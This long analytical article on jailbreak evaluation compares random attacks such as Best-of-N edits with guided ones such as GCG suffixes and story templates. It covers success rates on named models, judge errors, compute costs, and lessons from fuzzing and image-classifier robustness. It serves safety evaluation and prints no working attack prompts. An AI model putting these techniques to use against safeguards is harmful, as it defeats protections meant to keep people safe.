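The NeurIPS 2025 version of the Best-of-N study, by Hughes and colleagues, reports that the attack also works on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Results vary widely among models released in 2025 and 2026. With 100 attempts per request, He and colleagues broke two open models that OpenAI released in 2025, gpt-oss-20b on 92% of requests and gpt-oss-120b on 71%. In a separate test with 20 attempts, they broke the same two models on 33% and 36% of requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12%, GPT-5 on 7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2%.

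The low figures suggest that newer commercial models resist random edits better, but 20 attempts are too few to show how often they would fail after thousands. In the original study, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on only 8% of requests after 50 attempts but on half of them after 10,000.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) offers a larger sample, though of a different attack. It used h4rm3l, a system that disguises requests by combining text transformations, in a static form that didn't adapt to the target's answers. In about 50,000 attempts on each model, h4rm3l produced 80 confirmed failures on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 on Claude Fable 5, or roughly one in 600 and one in 3,000. Three families of adaptive and persuasive attacks produced more than nine-tenths of all confirmed failures on both models. The h4rm3l rates don't apply directly to Best-of-N, whose edits may work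 better or worse than static disguises.

Random attempts can show where a model is weak even when they succeed less often. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares random combinations of known jailbreak techniques with combinations chosen by experts from the same pool. The expert combinations had higher average success rates on every model. On Grok and Gemini, the two most susceptible models, ranking the ten pairs of model and subject area by success rate gave almost the same order for both approaches, with a rank correlation of 0.93. An evaluator who only needed to find the weakest areas on those two models could have learned nearly as much from the random combinations.

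## What counts as finding more failures

Two evaluators can run the same two attacks and disagree about which found more failures, because "more" has several meanings. It can mean that an attack succeeds at least once on more requests, produces more failing answers in total, reveals more distinct kinds of failure, produces worse failures, or reaches its first failure sooner.

### Five meanings of "more"

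In an invented comparison, a random attack and a guided one each make 100 attempts on each of the same five requests, continuing after any success. The random attack causes safety failures on four requests, but only eight of its 500 answers are failures, all because the model handles misspelled words badly. The guided attack causes failures on only two requests, but it keeps using what worked and gets 100 failures by exploiting three different weaknesses. It succeeds partly by softening the requests, and none of its answers contains usable detail, while three of the random attack's answers do. Each random attempt takes one second, and each guided attempt takes six.

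| What the evaluator counts | Random attack | Guided attack | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests broken at least once | 4 | 2 | Random |
| Failing answers | 8 | 100 | Guided |
| Distinct weaknesses | 1 | 3 | Guided |
| Answers with usable detail | 3 | 0 | Random |
| Attempts until the first failure | 40 | 10 | Guided |
| Seconds until the first failure | 40 | 60 | Random |

A developer who wants to repair the model needs to find distinct weaknesses, since a hundred examples of the same weakness may need only one repair. Someone deciding whether to release the model will care more about how many requests the attacks succeed on and how harmful the answers are.

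The inequality for choosing between random and guided attacks concerns only the expected number of failing answers. It doesn't determine how many requests will produce at least one failing answer, since most of a guided attack's failures may come from a few requests that are easy to attack.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they compared two defenses on Gemma 2 9B. SAGE, which has the target model assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, while a separate classifier stopped 95.6%. About twenty times as many attempts therefore got past the classifier as got past SAGE. But when each of 100 requests was tried 100 times, 12 got past SAGE at least once and 10 got past the classifier.

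They also graded how specific the failing answers were. On Llama 3.1 8B protected by SAGE, a code-completion template succeeded on 67 of 100 requests, but only 24 of the answers contained operationally useful detail. On Gemma 2 9B, it succeeded on 15, and only 1 answer contained such detail.

Attacks that break similar numbers of requests can differ in speed. Without a defense, the template broke only slightly more requests on Llama than random character edits did. But across three models, the median number of attempts to the first success was below 2 for the template and between 11 and 25 for the character edits. These medians exclude requests that an attack never broke, so they make an attack that breaks only easy requests look better than it is.

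### When two success rates are comparable

Even if everyone agrees to count broken requests, two success rates may measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research, sets out when a comparison between them is meaningful. The argument has five steps:

1. When researchers conclude that one attack is better than another, they generalize beyond the attempts they ran. Each success rate is an estimate, and the conclusion is about the underlying quantities.
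2. Each quantity depends on what counts as success, which population of requests the attack faces, what access and resources the attacker has, and how several attempts combine into one verdict per request.
3. Comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying quantities are themselves worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its quantity accurately ("measurement validity").
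4. With one attempt per request, the quantity is the probability that a single answer fails. With K attempts, it is the probability that at least one of K answers fails, which rises with K even if the attack gets no better.
5. A gap between one attack's best-of-K rate and another attack's single-attempt rate therefore can't show which attack is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

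Real attackers repeat their attempts, which is a good reason to report best-of-K, but both attacks in the comparison should then get K attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. Its designers reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. For their own attack, they sampled eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they ran 500 steps and judged one answer to the final suffix. If each answer to a request has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging answers to 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG builds, which would equalize the number of answers but not the computation.

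They then reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature lowered the hit rate on many requests but lifted it slightly above zero on others. For example, if two requests have hit rates of 40% and 0%, the average is 20% and 49 attempts will break only one. If the rates are 35% and 5%, the average is still 20%, but 49 attempts will almost certainly break the first and have a 92% chance of breaking the second.

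Repetition alone can also rival elaborate attacks. An earlier comparison of 17 attacks counted an attack as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but each plain request got only one attempt. On Llama 2 7B, the best attack succeeded on 88% of the requests and most of the others on less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of them succeeded at least once.

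There are reasons to be cautious about that figure. They used a different judge and, in this part of the argument, assume that it makes no mistakes, although 50 answers at a very high temperature give it many chances to make one. The requests were also weak. Of the ten in the list's political category, they found only one where complying would clearly violate the policy.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of an undirected attack and a guided one. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested DeepInception, which uses a fixed story template, on Vicuna 7B against an attack that rewrites the request in light of earlier results. When DeepInception got one answer and the rewriting attack got up to 25, the rewriting attack had a success rate of 64% and DeepInception 32%. When each got at most five answers, DeepInception's rate was 66%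 and the rewriting attack's was 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers doesn't explain its whole decline. DeepInception's rate roughly doubled because the researchers allowed it up to five answers instead of one.

### How repetition multiplies a judge's mistakes

An equal number of attempts still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison if the judge errs more on one attack's answers than on the other's. Let α be the true share of answers that fail, t the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers that it flags. For single attempts, the expected measured rate is

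t × α + f × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured failure rates are still 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures on one system and raises more false alarms on the other.

With repeated attempts, false alarms accumulate. If all N answers to a request are harmless and the judge's mistakes are independent,

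P(at least one false success) = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability of at least one false positive is 2% after 20 attempts and 63% after 1,000. A random attack that never works could appear to break 63% of requests with 1,000 attempts at each, while an equally useless guided attack with 20 attempts would appear to break 2%. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster on certain requests, so fewer requests are affected. If all the mistakes fell on one request in ten, at most 10% of requests could be false successes.

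Current judges have error rates much higher than 0.1% on difficult answers. The panel of judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. Its developers had tuned it to miss few hazardous answers, which tends to cause more false alarms. These rates come from answers to jailbreak prompts, which are harder to judge than answers to plain requests.

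Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge affects the failure count when nobody alters the prompt. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, at temperature 0.8. A check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as broken, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a language model with a detailed scoring guide counted 50%. One of the researchers read the answers informally and estimated about 42%. Some of the answers that passed the phrase check were incoherent text containing words from the request. But none of the three methods had counted any request as broken after a single attempt, so if the researcher's estimate is roughly right, repetition exposed many real failures as well as false ones.

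Errors by automatic judges seem especially likely to inflate the success rates of random attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests plain requests and four attacks on open models, using human labels to check answers that an automatic judge had flagged. It then multiplies each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. In the comparison the paper highlights, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest afterwards.

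This correction suits an attack that stops at its first flagged answer, but it undercounts successes when a request has several. Suppose 30% of flagged answers are truly harmful. A request with one flagged answer then has a 30% chance of being a real success, while a request with five has an 83% chance of including at least one truly harmful answer, if the judge's errors are independent. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. They also found that judges do little better than a coin flip, but they tested the judges only on answers that another judge had already flagged. This excludes the plain refusals that make up most of a random attack's results.

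### What the remedies cost

People can read every flagged answer, as in the original Best-of-N study. The workload depends on the judge's false-positive rate. With 1,000 attempts on each of 100 requests, a rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms, and a rate of 1% produces about 1,000. Reviewing these answers can't recover failures that the judge missed. It also complicates early stopping, because an attack that stopped at a false alarm has to resume with its remaining attempts, or the evaluator will underestimate the attack.

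Using a threshold takes less work. Vega and colleagues, for example, required three flagged answers out of 25 for replaced characters. But a threshold misses many attacks that succeed rarely. If a request has a true hit rate of 4%, at least one of 25 attempts will succeed 64% of the time, but at least three will succeed only 8% of the time. A threshold of three therefore discards most of the rare successes that repeated random attempts are meant to find.

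*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes judging the same answer several times and counting it only if every verdict is "harmful". This filters out mistakes caused by randomness in the judge's sampling. If a judge flags a particular harmless answer 10% of the time, five independent verdicts will all be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. But if it flags a particular real failure 90% of the time, requiring five "harmful" verdicts will reject that failure 41% of the time. Repetition also doesn't help with an answer that the judge misreads every time.

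Using different judges should help with such consistent mistakes. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, five models from different vendors reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree. The panel reviews only flagged answers, so it adds little work when successes are rare. The researchers had previously used three judges, but one approved nearly everything, so the panel was effectively a single vote. Even so, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were nearly unanimous about some requests and still disagreed with the human labels.

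An evaluator can also resend the successful prompt to the target. This tests whether the attack is reliable, not whether the first answer was harmful. Successful Best-of-N prompts worked again less than half the time on average, so requiring one successful repeat would reject most of the real failures.

### Crashes, bugs and repeated runs

Fuzz testers had the same problems with counting. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 papers and found a flaw in every evaluation. They then ran more than 50,000 processor hours of experiments with AFL and AFLFast, a version of AFL modified to find crashes faster.

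In fuzzing, a crash corresponds to a failing answer, and a bug to a distinct weakness. Many fuzzing papers counted "unique" crashes, which the fuzzer AFL identifies by the parts of the code that the program ran before crashing. To count bugs, Klees and colleagues built 812 later versions of the program cxxfilt and ran every crashing input on each. If the same fix stopped two inputs from crashing the program, they assigned both to the same bug.

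Nearly all of the 57,142 "unique" crashes came from nine bugs. Three bugs caused almost 56,000 of them, and the rarest caused two. AFLFast found many more unique crashes than AFL, but its lead in bugs per run was small and not statistically significant. In *SoK*, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024) later re-examined a fuzzer called MemLock on three programs. MemLock found significantly more unique crashes than AFL, but it found only three bugs, compared with AFL's four.

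Red-teamers could use this definition and treat two jailbreaks as one weakness if the same repair stops both. It would fit language models less well than software, because retraining a model can change its behavior on many unrelated inputs, whereas a software fix usually changes a few lines of code.

Results also vary by chance from run to run. In one run on a program called nm, AFL found about 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast. More than half of the 32 papers didn't mention repeated runs. Practice had improved only partly when Schloegel and colleagues examined 150 papers from 2018 to 2023. Of those papers, 63% used no statistical test, and 55% had at least one experiment with fewer than ten runs. Three runs per method are too few for the usual rank-based test to reach the 5% level, because even if two methods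 are equally good, there is a one in ten chance that every run of one will beat every run of the other.

A ranking can depend on the starting conditions, and more runs don't fix that. Klees and colleagues also tested AFL with its feedback turned off, which makes it undirected. Starting from an empty file, this version found no crashes in the video program FFmpeg in 24 hours, while AFL found a median of about 380 and AFLFast about 370. Starting from a small generated video, the undirected version found 5,000, AFL 102 and AFLFast 129. One bug can cause many crashes, so the undirected version's lead in bugs may have been much smaller. Running time can also reverse a ranking. On nm, with another set of starting files, AFLFast led by 4 crashes to 0 after six hours, but AFL led by 14 to 8 after 24.

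A new method may also look better because it was compared with a weak one. According to Schloegel and colleagues, 23% of the papers left out a relevant leading fuzzer or the tool their own fuzzer was built on. A few gave the fuzzers unequal resources. One paper gave each fuzzer the same number of program runs instead of the same amount of time, which favored slow fuzzers, just as counting only target calls favors attacks that use a lot of computation.

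### Five success rates for one attack

GCG is a common baseline in jailbreak research, but its reported success rates vary widely. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) lists five for the same model, Llama 2 7B, with requests from AdvBench. Zou and colleagues originally reported 88%. Later papers reported 68% (Guo and colleagues), 43% (Liu and colleagues), 33% (Zhu and colleagues) and 23.7% (Paulus and colleagues). A random attack that succeeded on half of the requests would beat only the last three results.

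Dotsinski and Eustratiadis think the randomness in GCG is the likely reason, but implementation and judging probably contribute. Their version stops early when it finds no better candidates for a while, which they say may slightly weaken it. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B was 34% when judged by refusal phrases, 18% by the language model and 4% by the trained classifier. Because the choice of judge alone can shift the rate by 30 points, a published GCG rate is not a usable baseline for a new random attack. Researchers need to rerun GCG several times on their own requests and score both attacks with the same judge.

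## The cost argument for random testing

If a random attack and a guided attack are tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge, a short calculation gives how often the random attempts, which each use fewer resources, must succeed to beat the guided ones.

### Deriving the inequality

Let a random attempt cost one unit and produce a failure with probability p. Let a guided attempt cost c units, including its share of the search, and produce a failure with probability q. With a budget of B units, the expected numbers of failures are

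random: B × p

guided: (B / c) × q.

Random attempts find more when B × p is greater than B × q / c. The budget cancels, which leaves

q / p < c.

The left side is the gain from guidance, and the right side is its cost. Rearranging the inequality as p > q / c shows that the break-even hit rate for random attempts is q / c. Above that rate, random attempts find more failures per unit of cost.

The value of c depends partly on costs that both methods share. If producing an answer costs a, judging it costs j, and guidance adds g to each attempt, then

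c = 1 + g / (a + j).

A slow target or a careful judge makes every attempt take more time or computation, which pushes c towards 1 and favors guidance. For example, the formulas of Ehghaghi and colleagues imply that a GCG step takes about 53 times as much computation as an attempt with a random template, for a target with 8 billion parameters and prompts and answers of typical length. If a judge of the same size also reads the answer at every step, the ratio falls to about 7.

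Sometimes guidance adds very little cost. *The Trojan Example* (2025) describes an attack in which a cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrites prompts for an expensive target, GPT-4o. Each round costs about $0.00010 for the rewriting and $0.00358 for the target's answer, so c is about 1.03. Feedback would therefore lower the cost per failure found if it raised the hit rate by more than 3% in relative terms.

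### When the assumptions fail

The expected number of failing answers doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the chance that a request fails at least once does. If attempts are independent, a budget of B gives random testing a success probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ and guided testing one of 1 − (1 − q)^(B/c). Random testing is then more likely to succeed when

ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) < c.

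For small hit rates, the left side is close to q / p, but for large ones it can be much bigger. Suppose random attempts succeed 20% of the time, and guided attempts cost five times as much and succeed 80% of the time. Five random attempts produce one failure on average, compared with 0.8 for a single guided attempt. But they have only a 67% chance of producing any failure, compared with 80% for the guided attempt, because some of them succeed on a request that has already failed.

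Hit rates also vary from request to request. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured this by creating 100 randomly changed versions of each request and sampling 300 answers to each version. In most of these experiments, the changes were random noise added to the numerical form of the model's input. Biroli fitted a bell curve to the logarithm of the requests' hit rates. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fit implies a median hit rate of about 1.2% and a mean of about 5%, since a few easy requests pull up the mean. With the fitted spread, 100 attempts would break about 63% of requests, compared with more than 99% if every request had a 5% hit rate.

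The inequality also gives every failure the same value. If a guided failure is worth v times as much as a random one, random testing is the better choice when v × q / p is less than c. The value of v is below 1 if the guided attack keeps exploiting one weakness or softens the requests, and above 1 if it gets more detailed answers.

### An ideal systematic tester

Software testers have worked out how large c can be before even an ideal systematic method loses to random testing. Böhme and Paul (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, divide a program's possible inputs into groups. Either every input in a group reveals the same error, or none reveals an error, so one test settles the matter for the whole group. They then compare two testers:

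- The random tester picks any input with equal probability, at a cost of one unit per test. It may test some groups many times and miss others.
- The systematic tester picks a group that it has not yet tested, at random, and tests one input from it. Each test costs c units, because the tester first has to analyze the program.

No real tool can do what the systematic tester does, because the tool would have to know the groups in advance. If the systematic tester is too slow, a real tool that chooses tests the same way but sometimes repeats a group will also be too slow.

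The tester aims for a "degree of confidence" x, meaning that the groups tried contain a share x of all inputs. If none of those groups revealed an error, the program works correctly on at least that share. This differs from the usual statistical meaning of confidence.

To cover a fraction x of the inputs, divided into k groups, the systematic tester is expected to need k × x tests, which take c × k × x units of time. The random tester covers new groups quickly at first, but its tests increasingly land in groups it has already tried. In an example with 100 equal groups and systematic tests that take c = 2 units each, the random tester has covered 55% of the inputs after 80 units of time, and the systematic tester 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units, and the systematic tester leads from then on.

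For groups of any size, a result from Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, gives Böhme and Paul's bound in four steps:

1. If group i holds a share zᵢ of the inputs, the probability that n random tests all miss it is (1 − zᵢ)ⁿ. It therefore adds zᵢ(1 − zᵢ)ⁿ to the expected share of inputs in untested groups.
2. That quantity is always less than 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. Large groups are unlikely to escape n tests, and small groups hold few inputs.
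3. The k groups together therefore leave an expected share of at most k/(en) untested. Setting this equal to 1 − x shows that the random tester needs at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests.
4. The systematic tester takes c × k × x units of time, so random testing is expected to finish first whenever

c > 1 / (e × x × (1 − x)).

The number of groups cancels in the last step because it lengthens both testers' work by the same factor, so the bound depends only on the confidence sought. The bound applies when x is at least 63%.

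Suppose a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester wants 90% confidence. The bound on c is 4.1, so the systematic tester must take less than 41 milliseconds per test. The table gives the limits for other confidence levels. It also gives the exact limit for a program whose groups are all the same size, which is −ln(1 − x) / x when there are many groups.

| Confidence sought | Limit for equal groups | Upper bound for any program |
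|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 ms | 23 ms |
| 90% | 26 ms | 41 ms |
| 95% | 32 ms | 77 ms |
| 99% | 47 ms | 372 ms |

A systematic tester that exceeds the upper bound is expected to lose on every program, but one that stays below it may also lose. For example, a systematic tester that takes 35 milliseconds per test loses at 90% confidence if the groups are equal in size. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) simulated programs with 1,000 groups and four distributions of group size. At 99% confidence, the actual limit on c never exceeded 7, although the bound allows 37.

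Berend and Kontorovich's analysis shows that, at 90% confidence, the bound is nearly exact for programs in which one group holds about 73% of the inputs and many equal groups share the rest. The supposedly ideal tester has a weakness on these programs because it chooses its next group at random and may leave the largest one until late. A tester that started with the largest group could take up to about 58 milliseconds per test and still keep pace with random testing. Böhme and Paul acknowledge that their analysis may not hold for methods that find large groups early.

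### Finding errors in a fixed time

A red-teamer usually wants to find as many failures as possible before the budget runs out, which is the second goal that Böhme and Paul analyze. Let T be the number of random tests that fit into the available time, and let z be the share of inputs in the smallest group that reveals an error. The systematic tester can find at least as many errors as the random one only if

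c ≤ (T / k) × 1 / (1 − (1 − z)ᵀ).

In their example, the aim is to run as many of a program's million paths as possible in one hour. A random test takes 10 milliseconds and has a one in 100 million chance of following the rarest path. By the formula, the systematic tool can take about one second per test, 100 times as long as a random test.

This restates the inequality from the start of the section. When the smallest group is so rare that random testing will probably miss it, the right side is close to (1/k) / z. The numerator is the systematic tester's chance of trying that group on its first test, and the denominator is the random tester's chance. The rarer a failure is among random inputs, the more effort it is worth spending to look for it systematically.

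In simulations, Böhme and Paul placed 20 errors among 1,000 groups, mostly in small ones. When a few groups were huge and most were tiny, 10,000 random tests found fewer than three of the errors on average. The systematic tester could take 100 times as long per test and still find as many. Because random testing works best early on, they also propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones later.

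### Program size and the model's idealizations

Böhme and Paul conclude that, for methods whose analysis time grows with program size, there must be a size beyond which random testing reaches the chosen confidence sooner. Analysis time often grows this way, while the bound on c depends on the confidence sought and not on program size. In a short German summary, *Über die Effizienz des Automatischen Testens*, they go further and call random testing the only efficient method above a certain size.

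This conclusion holds only if the time needed to choose each test keeps growing relative to the time needed to run a random one. If the analysis takes a fixed time, or if large programs slow both testers equally, c may never reach the bound. Random testing can also still be slow on large programs, because the number of tests it needs is roughly proportional to the number of groups.

Language models don't fit the testing model's other assumptions well. It assumes that the same input always produces the same result, but a language model that samples its answers can respond differently each time. It also assumes that every result is checked perfectly, while the judge of a language model's answers makes mistakes. Finally, it assumes that random tests cover all inputs evenly, but random edits stay close to one request. The measure of confidence is also a poor guide to safety, because an attacker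 can concentrate on the 10% of inputs that a tester with 90% confidence has not covered.

The result about program size doesn't apply to larger language models either. A GCG step and a sampled answer both require more computation as the target model grows, so the ratio between the computation each requires stays roughly the same.

### A worked example with GCG

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, estimate that one GCG step costs as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens each. For the price of 250 steps, an evaluator could therefore sample 250 × 92 = 23,000 answers. Suppose that a GCG run of this length has a 70% chance of breaking a request. Random attempts have the same chance if

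1 − (1 − p)^23,000 = 0.7,

which gives p = 0.0052%, or one success in about 19,000 attempts.

This comparison leaves out two costs. The factor of 92 covers additional answers to a prompt that the model has already processed, but the model has to process each newly edited prompt from the beginning. On Llama 3.1 8B, this adds about 3.2 trillion operations to the 3.8 trillion needed for the answer. (The figure comes from GCG's prompts, and a short request would need less.)

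Random testing also requires judging every answer, while the GCG run requires judging only the final one. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens, about the average for Ehghaghi and colleagues, therefore uses 32 trillion operations, more than eight times as many as writing the answer took.

| What each random attempt includes | Operations per attempt | Attempts for the price of 250 GCG steps | Break-even hit rate |
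|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 3.8 trillion | 23,000 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Processing a new prompt and writing the answer | 7 trillion | 11,800 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Both of these and judging the answer | 39 trillion | 2,100 | 1 in 1,800 |

The judge accounts for a smaller share of the compute when the target is larger. If the target had 70 billion parameters and the judge stayed the same, 250 GCG steps would use as much compute as about 7,900 fully judged attempts, and the break-even rate would be about one in 6,600.

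Some models fail far more often than any rate in the table. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, random character edits broke 89 of 100 requests on Llama 3.1 8B within 100 attempts. Well-defended models can be closer to the break-even point. The disguised requests succeeded about once in 3,000 attempts on Claude Fable 5, which falls between the rates in the first and last rows. At that rate, random attempts would cost less than a GCG run if the evaluator counted only the cost of writing answers, but more if the judge's cost were included. This comparison is hypothetical because Claude's weights are secret.

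The calculation also assumes that every request has the same hit rate. If the rates varied as widely as in Biroli's fit for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, random testing would need an average hit rate of about 0.4%, seven times the break-even rate in the last row, to break 70% of requests in 2,100 attempts.

The 70% is also an assumption. In 250-step runs on Llama 3.1 8B, Beyer and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 37% of requests when they sampled one answer per prompt and on 79% when they sampled 50. Sampling and judging 50 answers to the final prompt would add only about 2% to the cost of the run, so a GCG run that ends with a single answer is an unnecessarily weak baseline for comparison with random testing.

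### Attacks that work on many requests

The main objection to this calculation is that it counts the whole search against one request. Zou and colleagues showed that one GCG suffix can work on many requests, and when it does, the evaluator has to run the search only once. A random edit changes the wording of a particular request, so it usually can't be reused on another.

If an evaluator uses a suffix on m requests, each request takes 1/m of the compute for the search, plus the compute for one attempt with the suffix. The table shows the hit rate random attempts need to match a suffix that breaks 70% of the requests, assuming that finding this suffix also takes 250 steps with the same compute per step.

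| Requests sharing the suffix | Break-even hit rate, writing answers only | Break-even hit rate, with new prompts and judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 32% |

With 100 requests and the judge included, random testing gets only about 22 attempts per request. As the number of requests grows, c approaches 1, and random attempts can outperform the suffix only if their hit rate is higher.

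The objection depends on how well the suffix works on requests it wasn't optimized for. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each made for a single request. Most also worked on other requests, but their strength varied widely, and the study's example of a universal suffix is one that succeeds on at least 2% of 741 instructions. Trying an existing suffix takes about as much compute as a random attempt. A suffix that works on 2% of new requests is therefore better than a random edit only if the edit works less than 2% of the time.

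An attacker can also reduce computation by building suffixes on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues built suffixes on a model with half a billion parameters, where each step takes roughly a sixteenth of the computation it would on Qwen3-8B, and then used them against Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps. The success rate had levelled off by then, so a longer search would probably not have helped much.

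Whether reusing a suffix reverses the result therefore depends on how many requests the evaluation includes and how often the suffix works on new ones. Evaluators can show this by reporting the computing time for making an attack separately from the time for using it. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis do part of this by listing the computing time for 100 single-request GCG runs separately from the time for one universal suffix per model.

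## Whether the search signal points towards failures

The earlier comparison took the gain in hit rate, q / p, as given. That gain depends on the search signal, the quantity an optimized attack uses to choose its next input, such as a gradient, a loss or a judge's score. If inputs with a better signal are also much more likely to cause failures, guidance can multiply the hit rate by a very large factor. If they are no more likely to cause failures, guidance uses extra resources without raising the hit rate. If the signal leads away from failures, q / p falls below 1, and random attempts find more failures for the same resources even if guidance itself uses none.

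### Small changes to images

Guidance is most clearly useful against image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. An image made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a boundary separates points with different labels. The attacker wants to cross the boundary with a change too small for a person to notice. Suppose the boundary is flat near the image and lies at distance r from it.

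1. The shortest change that works has length r and points straight at the boundary. The gradient gives this direction.
2. Random noise of length R points in a random direction, and only the part of it that points at the boundary helps.
3. If a direction has length 1, the squares of its d components add up to 1, so they average 1/d and a typical component is about 1/√d. The useful part of the noise therefore has a typical size of R/√d. When d is large, it closely follows a bell curve.
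4. The noise crosses the boundary when its useful part exceeds r. The probability of this is about Φ(−r√d / R), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Noise therefore has to be about √d times as long as the best change to have a reasonable chance of working. A 224 by 224 pixel color image has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528, so √d is about 388.

| Length of the noise, compared with the best change | Probability that one random attempt works |
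|---|---|
| 10 times | less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ |
| 100 times | 1 in 19,000 |
| 200 times | 2.6% |
| 388 times | 16% |

A gradient step takes roughly as much computation as three ordinary runs of the classifier, so a 200-step attack takes about as much as 600 random attempts. With the same computation, random noise is less effective than the gradient attack unless the attacker may make the noise more than a hundred times as long as the best change.

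*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the √d rule holds for flat or gently curved boundaries. It also analyzed an attacker who draws m random directions and finds the best combination of them. This attacker needs a change only about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest change that works in any direction. When m is 1% of d, the change is about ten times as long, which may still be invisible. On four image networks, the measured lengths were on average within 10% of this prediction, for m down to 1% of d. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

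The argument depends on a limit on the perturbation's length, and jailbreaks have no such limit. An edited request can look odd as long as it keeps its meaning. Without a limit, R can reach r√d, at which point the formula implies that about one random attempt in six works. Edits that barely affect a reader's understanding can also be large changes for a language model, since they alter its tokens.

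The gradient is also less informative for text than for images. It describes the effect of very small changes, but an attacker has to replace whole tokens, which is why GCG also has to check each candidate's exact loss. Random edits to text can therefore have far higher hit rates than faint noise on an image could, as they did in the earlier tests of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Masked gradients

A gradient attack can fail even when the model has many failures to find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways that defenses make a classifier's gradients useless to an attacker, an effect known as gradient masking. Some defenses contain a step that has no usable derivative or is numerically unstable. Others change the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed from one random draw is a poor estimate. Others run the network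 in a long loop, which can make the gradient vanish or explode.

Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and one partially, mostly by repairing the gradient signal. When a defense cleaned up the image with a step that had no derivative but barely changed the image, they ran that step normally and treated its derivative as 1. When a defense was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. Four of the seven defenses fell to 0% accuracy, which showed that the original gradient attacks had missed existing failures.

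Random sampling uses no gradient, so masking doesn't affect it. Athalye and colleagues therefore include among their five warning signs of masked gradients the case where 100,000 or more random samples find a failure and a gradient attack finds none. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) made this a routine check in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They advise trying at least 10,000 random noise patterns on each image and confirming that these succeed less often than attacks with full access to the model. For gradient-free attacks in general, they also recommend comparing results image by image, since an average can hide cases where only the gradient attack failed.

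The reasoning is that an attacker with full access can do anything a random attacker can, including sending random inputs, so if the random attack still does better, something is wrong with the gradient attack. On this view, a better result from random testing is a reason to repair the gradient attack and run it again, but is little evidence of which method is better in general.

That inference assumes that the gradient attack ran until it stopped improving, which a fixed budget may not allow. On a small budget, random attempts can find more failures even when the gradient is sound, because each guided attempt takes too much compute. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to help separate the two explanations. If the gradient attack then catches up, the problem was too little compute. If its success rate has levelled off and random attempts still find failures that it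 misses, the gradient is probably misleading.

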